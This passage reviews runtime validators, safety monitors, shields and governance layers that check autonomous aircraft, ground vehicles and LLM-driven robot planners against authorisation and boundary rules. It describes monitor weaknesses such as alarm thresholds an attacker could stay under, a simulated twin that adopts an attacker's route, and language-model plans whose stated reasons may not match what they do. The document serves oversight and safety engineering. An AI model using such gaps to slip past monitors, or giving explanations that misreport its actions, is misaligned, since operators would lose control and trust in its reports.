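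The clearest demonstration took place in July 2023 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where testers programmed the autonomy of an Osprey MK III drone to leave its airspace. *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* (King, 2023) reports that each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the Watchdog disengaged the autonomy and sent the drone to a safe point. The tests consisted of five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours in the air. King doesn't say how many times the drone approached the boundary. A simple boundary is an easy case because the Watchdog needs only the drone's position and a map.

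In August 2025, an Osprey at Eglin flew with another company's software estimating its position without GPS. *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight* (King, 2025) does not mention a validator, but the test shows why one needs its own sensors. If the navigation software were wrong by a kilometre, a validator that used its output would have the same error.

### On board, at the ground station, or both

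The Navy's Atlantic Test Range in Maryland needed to keep uncrewed aircraft inside a corridor between two restricted areas. It wanted an aid for the operator that didn't require another processor on the aircraft, so it put the checker on the ground. Lutz and colleagues describe the resulting system, GUARDIAN, which uses TACE's boundary checks.

A ground validator adds no weight to the vehicle and can use radar, other aircraft's positions and the latest watch list, but it depends on the radio link both to learn what the vehicle is doing and to stop it. Delay also matters more as vehicles get faster. If it takes two seconds to receive data, check it and send a command, an aircraft at 30 knots travels about 31 metres in that time, and one at 250 knots about 257 metres.

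An on-board validator can hold a command within the vehicle even when the link is down, but it can't receive updates from elsewhere. If the duty officer withdraws an authorisation during the outage, the withdrawal won't reach the patrol aircraft, which can still act on the authorisation until the 120 seconds run out.

For the patrol aircraft, it is probably best to use both an on-board validator and a ground validator. The on-board validator holds readiness commands and enforces boundaries, while the ground validator checks the same decisions against wider information and alerts the operator. If they disagree, the on-board validator should keep the weapon safe until someone finds out why. The most likely innocent cause is that they have different versions of the rules.

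A person on the ground with an override switch is not a substitute for the validator. Bill D'Amico, who helped create TACE, argues in *Testing Without Being a Tester* (Barton, 2025) that automatic overrides become necessary when vehicles are out of sight, move quickly in a swarm or lose their link. He also suggests that tests of AI teams may need four radio networks: one for the team's own traffic, one to record the information each vehicle had, one for performance data and one for the safety checks. Designers can combine some of these networks if there is enough capacity, but then one failure could cut off communications for both the team and its monitor.

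### Runtime assurance

Johns Hopkins APL described TACE in 2023 as a runtime assurance watchdog. Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller they can't fully verify, because a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the complex one misbehaves. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture", which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto of using simplicity to control complexity.

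The current standard for aircraft is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an international standards body, lists this edition as active, and a contents list from the Japanese Standards Association shows the same edition in ASTM's 2026 volume. The standard divides a runtime assurance system into the complex function, such as the mission autonomy, and four trusted parts:

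- The input manager checks incoming data, for instance by testing whether speed and position readings fit together.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the vehicle, the complex function or both with a threshold.
- The recovery function produces commands intended to keep the vehicle in a safe state, such as a turn back to a loiter point.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

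The threshold must be set short of the vehicle's actual limit. Suppose the patrol aircraft flies straight towards a boundary at 50 metres per second, and its recovery function makes a level turn at a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn is *v*² / (*g* tan 30°), or about 440 metres, where *v* is the speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft may travel another 50 metres before the turn starts. With 15 metres added for position error, the monitor must act at least 440 + 50 + 15 = 505 metres inside the boundary, and somewhat earlier to allow time to roll into the turn.

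Wherever the complex function operates, runtime assurance also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the vehicle safe. Nagarajan and colleagues, describing a draft of the 2021 edition, say designers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there. For example, turning back to a loiter point may be safe at 1,000 metres but not just before landing, so the designers would need a different recovery for landing.

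The trusted parts can be simpler than the mission autonomy, but Nagarajan and colleagues say they need the same level of assurance as the function they replace would have needed. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the strictest level. Designers must also protect the monitor from unchecked data, through which the complex function could corrupt it.

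ASTM also allows a human to serve as the recovery function, which is reasonable if the person has enough time and a working link. But the F-16 pilot who passed out could not have recovered his aircraft, and neither could a remote operator who had lost the link. A specification that names a person as the recovery function should also name what takes over when that person doesn't respond.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that AI flew a modified F-16 through 27 intercepts of a crewed jet over eight flights, in a series that ended in April 2026. Another programme on the same aircraft tested "enhanced safety rules". The article doesn't say whether a separate monitor enforced them, so the flights are weak evidence for runtime assurance. The Osprey tests are smaller but more useful, because the testers deliberately provoked the behaviour that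 the Watchdog was supposed to stop.

### Safety monitors for ground vehicles

A ground vehicle is often safe when stopped, so its validator is easier to build than an aircraft's. Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) developed a Safety Monitor that slows or stops a vehicle that breaks a safety rule. NREC's *Safety for UGVs* describes the monitor as completely independent of the vehicle's other systems, with rules that depend on the mission and how close people are. The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an uncrewed ground vehicle, was the first vehicle to use the monitor.

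Both the Safety Monitor and TACE can override a vehicle, but they recover it differently. TACE has to keep flying the aircraft to a safe place, so it needs a path planner and a working autopilot. The Safety Monitor may need little more than control of the brakes, although stopping is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing. NREC says that independence lets engineers test and verify safe behaviour separately from the rest of the vehicle, but it gives no test results.

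In *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a 2025 paper for the engineering society SAE, Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan aim to keep vehicles safe while letting developers change hardware and software quickly. They are particularly concerned about complex vehicles that use a lot of open-source software and work among people. Separating the validator from the autonomy software is one way to do both, since developers can update the autonomy software without changing the validator's rules. If an update changes the command format, though, engineers must retest the connection between the two.

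### Redundant modules that sign and vote

BAE Systems, a British defence company, has patented a different approach, in which several modules do the same work. *Control systems for unmanned vehicles* (Cullen and Colosimo, 2018) describes a design in which the modules should produce substantially equivalent data when all are working correctly. A cryptographic unit signs each message, so the recipient can detect whether anyone has altered it. The next stage compares the signed messages and applies voting logic to obtain the data it will use.

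For example, suppose three modules calculate the vehicle's position, and each is wrong 1 time in 100. A majority vote can fail only when at least two modules are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 if their errors are independent. But if all three use the same faulty map, they can all calculate the same wrong position. Their signatures will still be valid, because a signature shows where a message came from and that nobody has changed it, not that its contents are correct.

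Voting also doesn't determine whether the vehicle has permission to act. Three healthy modules could all command readiness at minute 42 with no authorisation on record. Signed messages and voting can protect the data a validator uses, but the validator must still compare the action with the rules.

### Protecting the validator's rules and updates

TACE lets a test director or range safety officer change its limits during a flight. This is useful when, for example, another aircraft enters the range, but an attacker or a mistaken officer could remove a limit in the same way. A specification should therefore require every rule change to have its own authorisation.

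The mission autonomy should not have permission to change the validator's rules. The people responsible should sign each set of rules, and the validator should reject any set that has an invalid signature or is an older version than the one it already has. It makes sense to require two people to approve any change that loosens a limit. If the link drops during an update, the validator should keep the old set intact until it has received all of the new one. It should also log each change and show the operator which version is in force.

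Updates can reintroduce a shared failure that the designers worked to remove. If one maintenance laptop installs software on both the mission autonomy and the validator, a fault or intrusion on the laptop can reach both. Separate staff should install the two updates by separate routes, and preferably at different times.

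## Detecting an inappropriate decision before it takes effect

Developers most often monitor autonomous systems by checking that values stay within set ranges. In the 2019 survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, range checks made up 29% of the answers about run-time monitoring, checks of requirements 21%, and checks that commanded actions have their intended results 16%. A range check would miss the readiness command at minute 42, because only the permission is missing and the aircraft's speed, height and position are all normal.

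Researchers have published at least four other methods: a two-layer monitor, a simulated twin, a stream-based monitor and a shield. Each checks the vehicle's behaviour against a different reference, so each detects different wrong decisions.

### Cranfield's two-layer monitor

Felix, Economou and Knowles (2014), in *UAS Behaviour and Consistency Monitoring System for Countering Cyber Security Threats*, describe a monitor they designed at Cranfield University in Britain to catch malicious code and false commands that arrive over a vehicle's data links. Its lower layer checks individual software functions, and its upper layer checks whether the whole vehicle is behaving as its mission requires.

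The lower layer covers only functions that directly control a physical task, such as moving the ailerons or capturing camera data. According to Mobility Engineering, it tests whether each action is legal, applicable and appropriate. Here, "legal" means within the function's operating and physical limits. An action is applicable if the vehicle can carry it out in the present context. The article's example of appropriateness makes sense only if an appropriate action is one that breaks none of the user's rules, but the article defines appropriate actions as ones that "could be legal and applicable, but against bespoke rules set by the user", which describes inappropriate ones.

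On a data link, for example, transmitting faster than the transmitter's rated speed is illegal and could damage the transmitter. Sending video while the camera is off is inapplicable. Sending video at the rated speed with the camera on is legal and applicable, but the user may declare it inappropriate on a stretch of the route where an enemy could track the signal and shoot the aircraft down. The command at minute 42 is inappropriate in this sense.

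For each function, the designers prepare a record of its possible actions, the rules for them, the expected inputs and outputs, and a safe state. The monitor then works through the functions one at a time:

1. It loads the function's record.
2. It takes a snapshot of the function's inputs and outputs.
3. It searches the record for a state that matches the outputs, and then checks whether the inputs justify that state.
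4. If either search fails, it flags the function as possibly tampered with.
5. It recommends that the upper layer take the vehicle to the safe state for a flagged function. If it finds no problem, it moves on to the next function.

On the patrol aircraft, the output "ready" would match a known state of the weapon controller. But the second search would fail, because the inputs that justify this state include a fresh authorisation and the actual inputs would not.

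The monitor might flag an inappropriate action too late to stop it. According to the article, declaring an action inappropriate blocks it. But in the listed steps, the monitor reads outputs that the function has already produced, so it can block a command only if the designer makes the command pass the check before it is carried out. The monitor also checks the functions one at a time, so with 50 functions and 10 milliseconds for each, it checks a given function only once every half second.

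The upper layer relies on the vehicle's stance. An aircraft flying towards its target with no threat nearby is in "passive-navigation", and it changes to "avoidance-navigation" if a threat appears that it can avoid. Each stance lists the subsystems involved and how they should behave. The upper layer confirms that the lower layer has flagged none of these subsystems, checks that the vehicle can meet the conditions for the stance, and then watches for deviations.

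There are too many possible routes to list, so the upper layer scores each route on projected fuel use, distance to base and distance to the objective. It flags a new route if its score falls outside a set threshold. It also uses an inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the vehicle's own motion and needs no radio signal that an attacker could fake.

The article gives no formula for the score. Suppose it is the percentage of fuel used plus half of each distance in kilometres, and the monitor flags any change of more than 15 points:

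| Route | Fuel used | Distance to base | Distance to objective | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 40 km | 10 km | 55 | – |
| Attacker's waypoint, far from base | 42% | 70 km | 35 km | 94.5 | Flagged |
| Shortcut through the border buffer | 29% | 40 km | 10 km | 54 | Passed |

The forbidden shortcut has about the same cost score as the original route. The score can reveal an unusual route, but the validator needs a separate rule for the border.

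In a simulation of the landing stance, the upper layer checked that the landing lights' power draw stayed within a set tolerance. When the power began to oscillate after 200 seconds, the upper layer flagged it, but the lower layer did not, because the outputs of the lights' software still matched its inputs. A weapon controller could likewise process its inputs correctly and report "safe" while a faulty switch leaves the weapon ready, so the validator should measure the weapon's state directly.

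One fault in one simulation can't establish the article's conclusion that the two layers provide complete coverage. Both layers could also miss a violation if the vehicle is in the wrong stance. For example, if the software mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and switches to a stance that permits weapons, the upper layer won't flag the weapon becoming ready. The article doesn't explain how the vehicle chooses its stance, so anyone who adopts the design has to work out how to make that choice trustworthy.

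When the monitor finds a problem, it sends the vehicle to a safe state. Alerting an operator is not central to the published design. The design treats every broken rule as possible tampering, so an authorisation that expired ten seconds ago would get the same response as an intrusion. On the patrol aircraft, it would be better to return the weapon to safe and tell the operator which rule failed.

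Controllers can still change the mission in flight without setting off the monitor. Before departure, they store the same set of one-time pads (random single-use keys) on the ground and in the vehicle. They encrypt the new mission profile with one of the pads, and once the vehicle decodes and loads the profile, the monitor accepts the new behaviour. Encrypting with a one-time pad keeps the profile secret but doesn't show whether someone altered it in transit, so the profile should also carry a signature.

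### Comparing the aircraft with a simulated twin

A monitor can also detect a change of route without rules about routes. *Design and Test of an Autonomy Monitoring Service to Detect Divergent Behaviors* (Almannaei, 2020), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a ground-station service that flies a simulated twin on the same flight plan as the real aircraft. If the two diverge, something has probably changed the real aircraft's course.

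Before take-off, the service copies the mission and settings from the aircraft to the twin. During the flight, it copies the aircraft's wind estimate to the twin every half second so that the wind pushes both equally. It also compares their positions and alerts the operator when they are more than 100 metres apart horizontally or 15 metres vertically. It then loads the aircraft's new route into the twin and runs the simulation at three times normal speed until the twin catches up.

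Almannaei tested the service in simulation, with a second simulated aircraft standing in for the real one. The aircraft flew around a square mile near San Francisco's airport at 22 metres per second. A separate program changed the wind or the flight plan without going through the operator's controls, as an attacker might. In 39 trials, the service detected all 95 route and altitude changes the program made. It also raised false alarms in two of the 18 trials in which only the wind changed. Both came just after take-off, probably because the twin did not yet have an accurate wind estimate.

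If the 95 events were independent, we could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3%. But the trials repeated a few kinds of attack, and the changes of route were easy to detect because the false route was half a mile from the planned one, about eight times the alarm threshold. An attacker who moved the whole route by 80 metres would not have set off the alarm.

A more serious weakness is that, after an alarm, the service proceeds as if the operator has accepted the new route. In one trial, the twin joined the attacker's route after 4.5 seconds, and the service returned to normal monitoring. An operator who was looking elsewhere could easily miss the change. The alert should stay on the screen until the operator accepts or rejects the new route, and Almannaei recommends that a future version prompt the operator before the twin follows. The twin also needed several attempts to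 catch up in about 45% of cases, which could produce repeated alerts about one event.

The twin can reveal problems that no rule-writer thought of, but only if they move the aircraft off its planned course. If someone loads a forbidden route before take-off, the service copies it to the twin, and both follow the same route, so there is no alert. The twin also can't reveal the problem at minute 42, because making the weapon ready doesn't change the aircraft's course.

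### Checking streams of data

Checking the readiness rule requires a monitor that can compare commands with authorisations over time. A stream is a sequence of timestamped values, such as altitude readings. A stream-based monitor takes the vehicle's data as input streams, computes new streams from them, and sends an alert when a stated condition becomes true.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) uses RTLola, a language for such monitors. In its simplest example, the monitor calculates the average altitude over the last 60 seconds, once a second, and alerts the operator if the average is above 300. For the patrol aircraft, the inputs would include weapon commands and entries in the authorisation record. The monitor would compute the age of the latest valid authorisation and send an alert if a readiness command arrived when that age was over 120 seconds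 or no authorisation existed.

RTLola developed from an earlier language called Lola. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, used Lola to monitor an uncrewed aircraft system at the German Aerospace Center. Each of their monitors checked a different part of the system:

- **Sensors.** A specification of 37 lines compares the distance between successive GPS positions with the distance the aircraft could have covered at its measured speed. It reports an invalid signal if the GPS distance is more than a metre too long.
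- **Flight phases.** A specification of 43 lines detects periods of steady flight, measures how far the aircraft departs from its commanded velocity, and warns of low fuel and power.
- **Mission decisions.** A third specification follows the mission software from state to state, so that it can detect a forbidden change. It also sets a limit of 20 seconds for landing.

The third is closest to what a validator does, and it shows how easily a short rule can go wrong. As printed, its alert can never sound, because it requires the landing timer to exceed 20 seconds while the aircraft is in its landing state, and the timer is always zero in that state. The version the team ran may have been different. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) prints a later flight-phase specification that also appears to contain a mistake. If the usual order of operations applies, it adds one rotor's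 speed to half of the other's instead of averaging the two. Testers should therefore make every alert sound at least once before they take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

Adolf and colleagues tested the monitors on a real flight computer connected to a simulated world. The flight software processed data 50 times a second, and running the monitors did not change that rate. Processing readings in batches of 100 shifted the timing slightly, and collecting each batch at that rate would also delay an alert by up to two seconds. In separate tests on recorded data, the monitors used less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. Both sets of tests measured the load on the computer, not the time between a violation and its alert.

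The monitors shared that computer with the flight controls, so a fault in it could have stopped both. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* describes software that can avoid this by translating a specification into a circuit on a configurable chip, which can run separately from the flight computer. The software first analyses the specification for consistency and resource use.

Baumeister and colleagues later worked with Volocopter, a German aircraft manufacturer, to test the monitors on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms. The team ran the monitors first on recorded flights, then in simulation, then on the actual hardware, and finally during a test flight. The data arrived in a different form at each stage. Any change to the specification would have meant repeating the earlier tests, so the team left it unchanged and built a layer of adapters around the monitor.

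During the flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground control station. The specifications the team installed there detected the phase of flight and checked the geofence, the boundary the drone must not cross. The geofence monitor also estimated the time until a breach. Another specification reports a violation if a remote-control computer loses its main controller and does not switch to the backup within 200 milliseconds. This deadline applies to the equipment and does not measure how fast the monitor sends an alert.

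Baumeister and colleagues do not report how many alerts the pilot received or whether any were false. The flight shows that a monitor built this way can work with a real aircraft and its ground station, but it does not establish a detection rate. The monitor only informed the pilot, and the team suggests adding automatic responses next.

Engineers can generate some of the rules automatically. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a system for a Yamaha RMAX helicopter, used in a rescue scenario that included delivering supplies to injured people. The mission plan and the conditions that the monitor checks are written in the same logic, so the software can extract some conditions from the plan. This saves work and helps detect actions that fail. But a validator shouldn't get its permissions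 this way, because if the plan included an unauthorised action, the resulting rule would treat that action as expected.

More recent flight evidence is limited. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors read status data that other components on the vehicle published, so an error in that data could have caused them to give wrong results.

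The closest recent test of a permission rule comes from air traffic control. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) replays two accidents through a monitor. One is Comair Flight 5191, in which the pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway. The monitor compared the runway controllers had authorised over the radio with the runway the aircraft was on, and flagged the error during the take-off roll. The take-off was an ordinary action without the right permission, much like the command at minute 42. But the researchers rebuilt the data from official investigation reports, so the replay can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms at a busy airport. Pilots may also still be able to brake during the roll, whereas an equally late alert about a weapon would come after the weapon had started to become ready.

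### Shields that correct a command

A shield sits between the planner and the autopilot. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes one that replaces a command only if passing it on would make a violation unavoidable.

Their example is a drone on a surveillance mission with 15 waypoints and six rules:

1. Fly only between connected waypoints.
2. Do not stay where communication is unreliable.
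3. Leave a restricted zone within two time steps.
4. Do not visit an adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
5. When a ground sensor reports a possible target, visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. When the battery is low, return to the landing site within ten steps.

Suppose the drone is four steps from the landing site when its battery runs low. The planner can let it loiter for six steps, because the four steps remaining will be enough to get home. On the seventh step, the shield replaces the command to loiter with one to fly to the first waypoint on the way back.

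Software identifies these decisions in advance. It lists the combinations of waypoint and rule status, such as "four steps from home with six steps left", and marks those in which the drone has broken a rule. It then works backwards and marks the combinations from which the drone can no longer be guaranteed to keep the rules. The shield blocks any command that leads to a marked combination.

The hardest part is handing control back after the shield overrides a command. In Humphrey and colleagues' example, the operator tells the drone to watch waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone, and stay there. The shield lets the drone fly to waypoint 12 but replaces the command to stay with one to go to waypoint 15. The planner continues as if the drone were still at 12. It next commands the drone to fly to 13, which the drone can't reach directly from 15, so the shield has to send it another way.

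An earlier type of shield had to guarantee that such corrections would end within a fixed number of steps. No shield could guarantee that on this mission, because new commands could keep the drone behind the plan indefinitely. Where no such limit can be guaranteed, the "admissible" shield ends the correction as soon as the planner's commands allow, for instance if the planner stays at one waypoint long enough for the drone to catch up.

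Until then, the operator may believe the drone is at waypoint 12 when it is at waypoint 15, and might authorise an action for the wrong place. A specification should therefore require the shield to show the operator both the original command and its replacement.

Shields also take time to compute. On a 2.6 GHz computer, Humphrey and colleagues needed 12 seconds to build one for the first rule, 28 seconds for the first four rules, and 690 seconds for the first and sixth together. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of states needed to represent the rules. They list no time for all six rules together and report no flight test. If a commander changed the battery rule during a mission, building a new shield could take more than ten minutes on similar hardware, and the old rule would stay in force until the new shield was ready.

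### The four methods at minute 42

The readiness command is easier for a shield to handle than the drone's route, because the shield only has to replace "ready" with "safe". The table assumes that someone has entered the authorisation rule for every method that can use one.

| Method | What it compares | Result at minute 42 | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield's monitor | The weapon controller's inputs and outputs with the user's rules | Flags the controller and recommends its safe state | After the controller issues its output, unless the designer puts the check in the command's path |
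| Simulated twin | The aircraft's position with the twin's | No alert, because the aircraft is on course | Never |
| Stream-based monitor | The command with the clock and the authorisation record | Alerts the operator | When the command message arrives |
| Shield | The command with the rules and the authorisation record | Replaces "ready" with "safe" | Before the command reaches the weapon |

An engineer could extend the twin to simulate the weapon too. The service would then report that the aircraft's weapon was ready while the twin's was safe, but only after the aircraft's weapon had changed state.

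For the patrol aircraft, a reasonable combination is a stream-based rule that controls a switch in the weapon's command path and a twin at the ground station to detect unexplained route changes. The switch would hold the command as a shield does, without the need to compute a shield for the whole mission.

### How early to warn

A warning margin is the distance or time between an alert and the violation it is meant to prevent. A wider margin leaves more time to respond, but it also triggers alerts for more actions that are permitted.

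Almannaei's simulations show how this works. When two aircraft flying at speed *v* start from the same point on courses that differ by an angle *θ*, the distance between them after *t* seconds is 2*vt* sin(*θ*/2). At 22 metres per second, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Delay for a 90° change of course | Delay for a 10° change | Separation in nine simulated flights with no attack on the route |
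|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.6 s | 5 s | 18.5 m on average, so false alarms would be common |
| 50 m | 1.6 s | 13 s | 52.4 m on average in one flight, so a long false alarm would be likely |
| 100 m | 3.2 s | 26 s | No false alarms |

A safety pilot told Almannaei that a horizontal error of 20 metres would already suggest a problem. Almannaei thought this was too strict and recommended 50 to 60 metres, partly because the upper control limit averaged 44.8 metres across the trials. Control limits come from factory quality control, where they mark the edge of normal variation.

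However, the calculation behind that limit doesn't suit distances, because the result depends on the unit of measurement. The thesis's figures fit the formula for a chart that counts defects, in which the limit is the average plus three times its square root. In one trial, the average separation was 28.15 metres and the limit was 44.06 metres. Had Almannaei measured the same flight in feet, the limit would have been equivalent to about 37 metres. It would be better to record the separation over many normal flights and choose a threshold that it rarely exceeds.

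The margin also depends on who has to respond. *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems* (Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues) describes ICAROUS, a NASA system for small uncrewed aircraft. Its monitors report how severe a predicted violation is, how soon it will happen, and the last moment at which it can be prevented. In a flight test at Langley, the team planned a route through no-fly zones over two road intersections, and ICAROUS steered the aircraft around both.

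When the patrol aircraft flies straight towards a boundary at 50 metres per second, the automatic turn must start at least 505 metres away. If the operator needs ten seconds to respond first, the alert must come 500 metres earlier, at 1,005 metres. An alarm triggered by distance alone would then sound throughout any permitted flight parallel to the boundary and 800 metres from it.

An alarm based on predicted time to a breach would stay silent on that line, because the aircraft is getting no closer. To give the same warning on a direct approach, it would have to sound when the predicted time fell below 20.1 seconds. But planned turns could still set it off. If the aircraft approaches the boundary head-on and makes a planned turn, coming no closer than 600 metres, a prediction based on its current heading will stay below 20.1 seconds for nearly six seconds of the turn.

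The designer could make the alarm wait six seconds to see whether the danger passes, but in a real emergency the aircraft would fly another 300 metres in that time. The monitor could instead include the planned turn in its prediction. That would prevent the false alarm, but the prediction would be wrong if the mission autonomy failed to make the turn, which is one of the failures the validator is meant to catch.

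A designer can also set the alarm threshold by choosing what proportion of violations the monitor may miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* calibrates its alerts on simulated flights before the real one. In a simplified version, suppose 99 simulated flights end in a violation, and the monitor gives each a danger score before the violation occurs. If the designer sets the alarm at the fifth-lowest of these scores, the chance of missing the next violation is at most 5%. Reducing that to 1% requires setting the alarm at the lowest score, which means more harmless flights will trigger it. These limits depend on the next flight resembling the simulated ones.

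The validator has no distance to measure for the readiness command, but it could still warn early by reading the mission autonomy's plan. If the plan includes a readiness command in 60 seconds and no authorisation is on record, the operator would have a minute to find out why. Plans may change, however, and if the autonomy dropped half of these plans before acting on them, half of the early alerts would be about commands it never sent. The early alert can therefore be a quiet notice, with a louder one reserved for a command the validator has held.

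## Checking decisions made by learned planners and language models

Humphrey and colleagues could compute their shield because the drone had only 15 waypoints, and Brutzman and colleagues could review a whole mission because it could unfold in only 18 ways. A planner built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, has no such list of options and can turn an order in plain English into a sequence of actions that nobody considered before the mission.

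The set of commands is still limited. The patrol aircraft has one command for making its weapon ready, and the validator can hold that command at minute 42 whether a hand-written program or a language model sent it. It is harder to catch a harmful combination of permitted steps, or to apply a rule that depends on what the planner reports seeing.

Language models also give reasons for their plans, but those reasons are themselves generated text and may not be what produced the plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that exploits differences between what a robot says and does. In the paper's own system, the planner explains how its plan avoids each harm, but the model that judges the plan never receives the explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't get an unsafe plan approved.

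In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into records of an AI agent's clinical work and asked six language models to find them. The models were much more reliable when they had access to the clinical evidence. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. A vehicle's validator should therefore judge the proposed action against evidence and keep the planner's explanation in the log for investigators.

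Perception is the third difficulty. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) showed a language model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist was riding a red one. They asked it twice whether the bicycle was relevant to the search, and it answered yes once and no once.

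### CAIRN's guardrails for drone swarms

The bicycle example comes from the design of CAIRN, which directs a swarm of small search-and-rescue drones. When a drone's camera detects a possible clue, CAIRN uses a series of prompts to have a language model assess the clue's relevance, work out what it implies and propose a change to the search. It also prompts the model to list safety and legal concerns and decide whether to involve the operator.

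CAIRN also keeps a probability for each of five search strategies. Suppose it gives 65% to searching the region around the child's last known position and 12% to searching waterways. A drone then finds a red hat in a lake, and the software rates the clue "high" on every scale, which counts as 0.8. CAIRN multiplies the waterways probability by 1.8 and rescales all five to total 100%. The waterways probability rises to 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.88), or about 20%, and the region search falls to 59%. The region search still dominates, so the drones need the operator's permission to switch.

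When no strategy dominates, the drones have more freedom. If four strategies are each between 21% and 23%, a drone may switch among them and only has to notify the operator. This is reasonable for a search, because any of the four might be the best. It would be a bad way to handle permissions, because a drone that is unsure whether an action is allowed has a reason to ask the operator first.

Whether a drone needs approval also depends on the resources an action would use. It may make a two-minute detour on its own to inspect a red object in a tree, but it queues a detour that uses many more resources for approval by the operator or the swarm's planning software. To handle conflicts between principles, CAIRN uses three language models, called "advocates", to review the plan for safety, ethics and regulation. If a drone proposes crossing protected airspace to investigate a capsized boat, the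 regulatory advocate might object while the ethical advocate supports the flight. If the advocates can't agree, CAIRN sends the decision to the operator with the concerns raised in their reviews.

The safety envelope is the part most like a validator, because it works independently of all this reasoning. It sets altitude and range limits, forbidden areas and a battery reserve, which no plan may violate. But the article doesn't explain what happens to the envelope when an operator approves a flight into forbidden airspace. A specification should define that approval as opening one area for a stated period.

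Cleland-Huang and colleagues had built only some of this design:

| Part of the design | Status in the article |
|---|---|
| Strategy probabilities, reasoning about clues, operator's confirmation | Ran in simulation |
| Advocates' alerts on the operator's screen | Existed in an earlier system |
| Advocates that debate and refer conflicts to the operator | In development |
| Safety envelope | Described, with no reported test of it stopping a drone |
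| CAIRN on physical drones | Planned for autumn 2025 |

The simulation used seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. A language model had described each clue's image in advance, so the simulation didn't test live perception. The researchers report that CAIRN behaved as expected, but give no rate of wrong decisions or unnecessary alerts. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds. Five in a row would take 150 to 225 seconds, long enough for a 120-second authorisation to expire.

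### A separate governance layer

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) let the planner control the robot only by requesting "capabilities", such as grasping an object, that engineers have packaged beforehand. Each package states what permissions the capability needs, how risky it is, where it may run and whether it can be undone. The validator therefore again has a list of options to check, though the planner can still combine them in unforeseen ways.

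A request then passes through a governance layer:

1. An admission check confirms that the capability is registered and permitted in the current environment.
2. A policy check examines details such as speed and location, and allows, modifies, denies or refers the request to a person.
3. A watcher monitors the action while it runs.
4. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager can retry, return the robot to a safe state or hand over to a person.

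The researchers compared this layer with five alternatives on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task. Half the trials included an unauthorised request, and the rest included a disturbance, such as excessive force or a person coming too close, during an authorised action.

| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during the action | Successful recoveries |
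|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Simple fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Written "constitution" applied before the action | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Two-stage check before the action | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The three best methods intercepted the same share because they used the same admission and policy checks. The paper also proves that the layer applies those checks to every request before it can reach the robot, but not that it decides every request correctly. In one set of results, 17 of 507 unauthorised actions got through.

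The 61.3% figure tells us little about how well a real monitor would work, because it largely reproduces the researchers' own settings. They set the watcher's chance of noticing a violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment, for an average of 0.6. Detection was worst for people coming too close, at 24.8%, because the watcher reacted to that signal only in the environment designated as shared with people. A robot that mistook a shared environment for another kind would also fail to react to people coming too close.

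The layer refused none of 493 authorised requests, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation. They report no false-alarm rate for the watcher. They also generated the human approvals at random, so the experiment tested whether the layer waits for approval but not whether people approve the right things. The experiment's best-supported finding is that a check that ends when the action begins can't detect a violation that starts later.

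### When the released code differs from the design

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared another of their systems with its own documentation. It was a simulated robot with learned skills and a safety layer that was supposed to screen every action. They found several safeguards that existed only on paper:

| Described safeguard | What the released code does |
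|---|---|
| Enforces time limits and falls back to another skill or a safe stop | Calls the skill directly, with neither path present |
| Checks that skills have compatible inputs and outputs | Contains no such check |
| Logs the robot's state and the duration of each action | Records only the type and step of each intervention |
| Limits contact force to 20 newtons | Limits the size of the movement command and reads no force |
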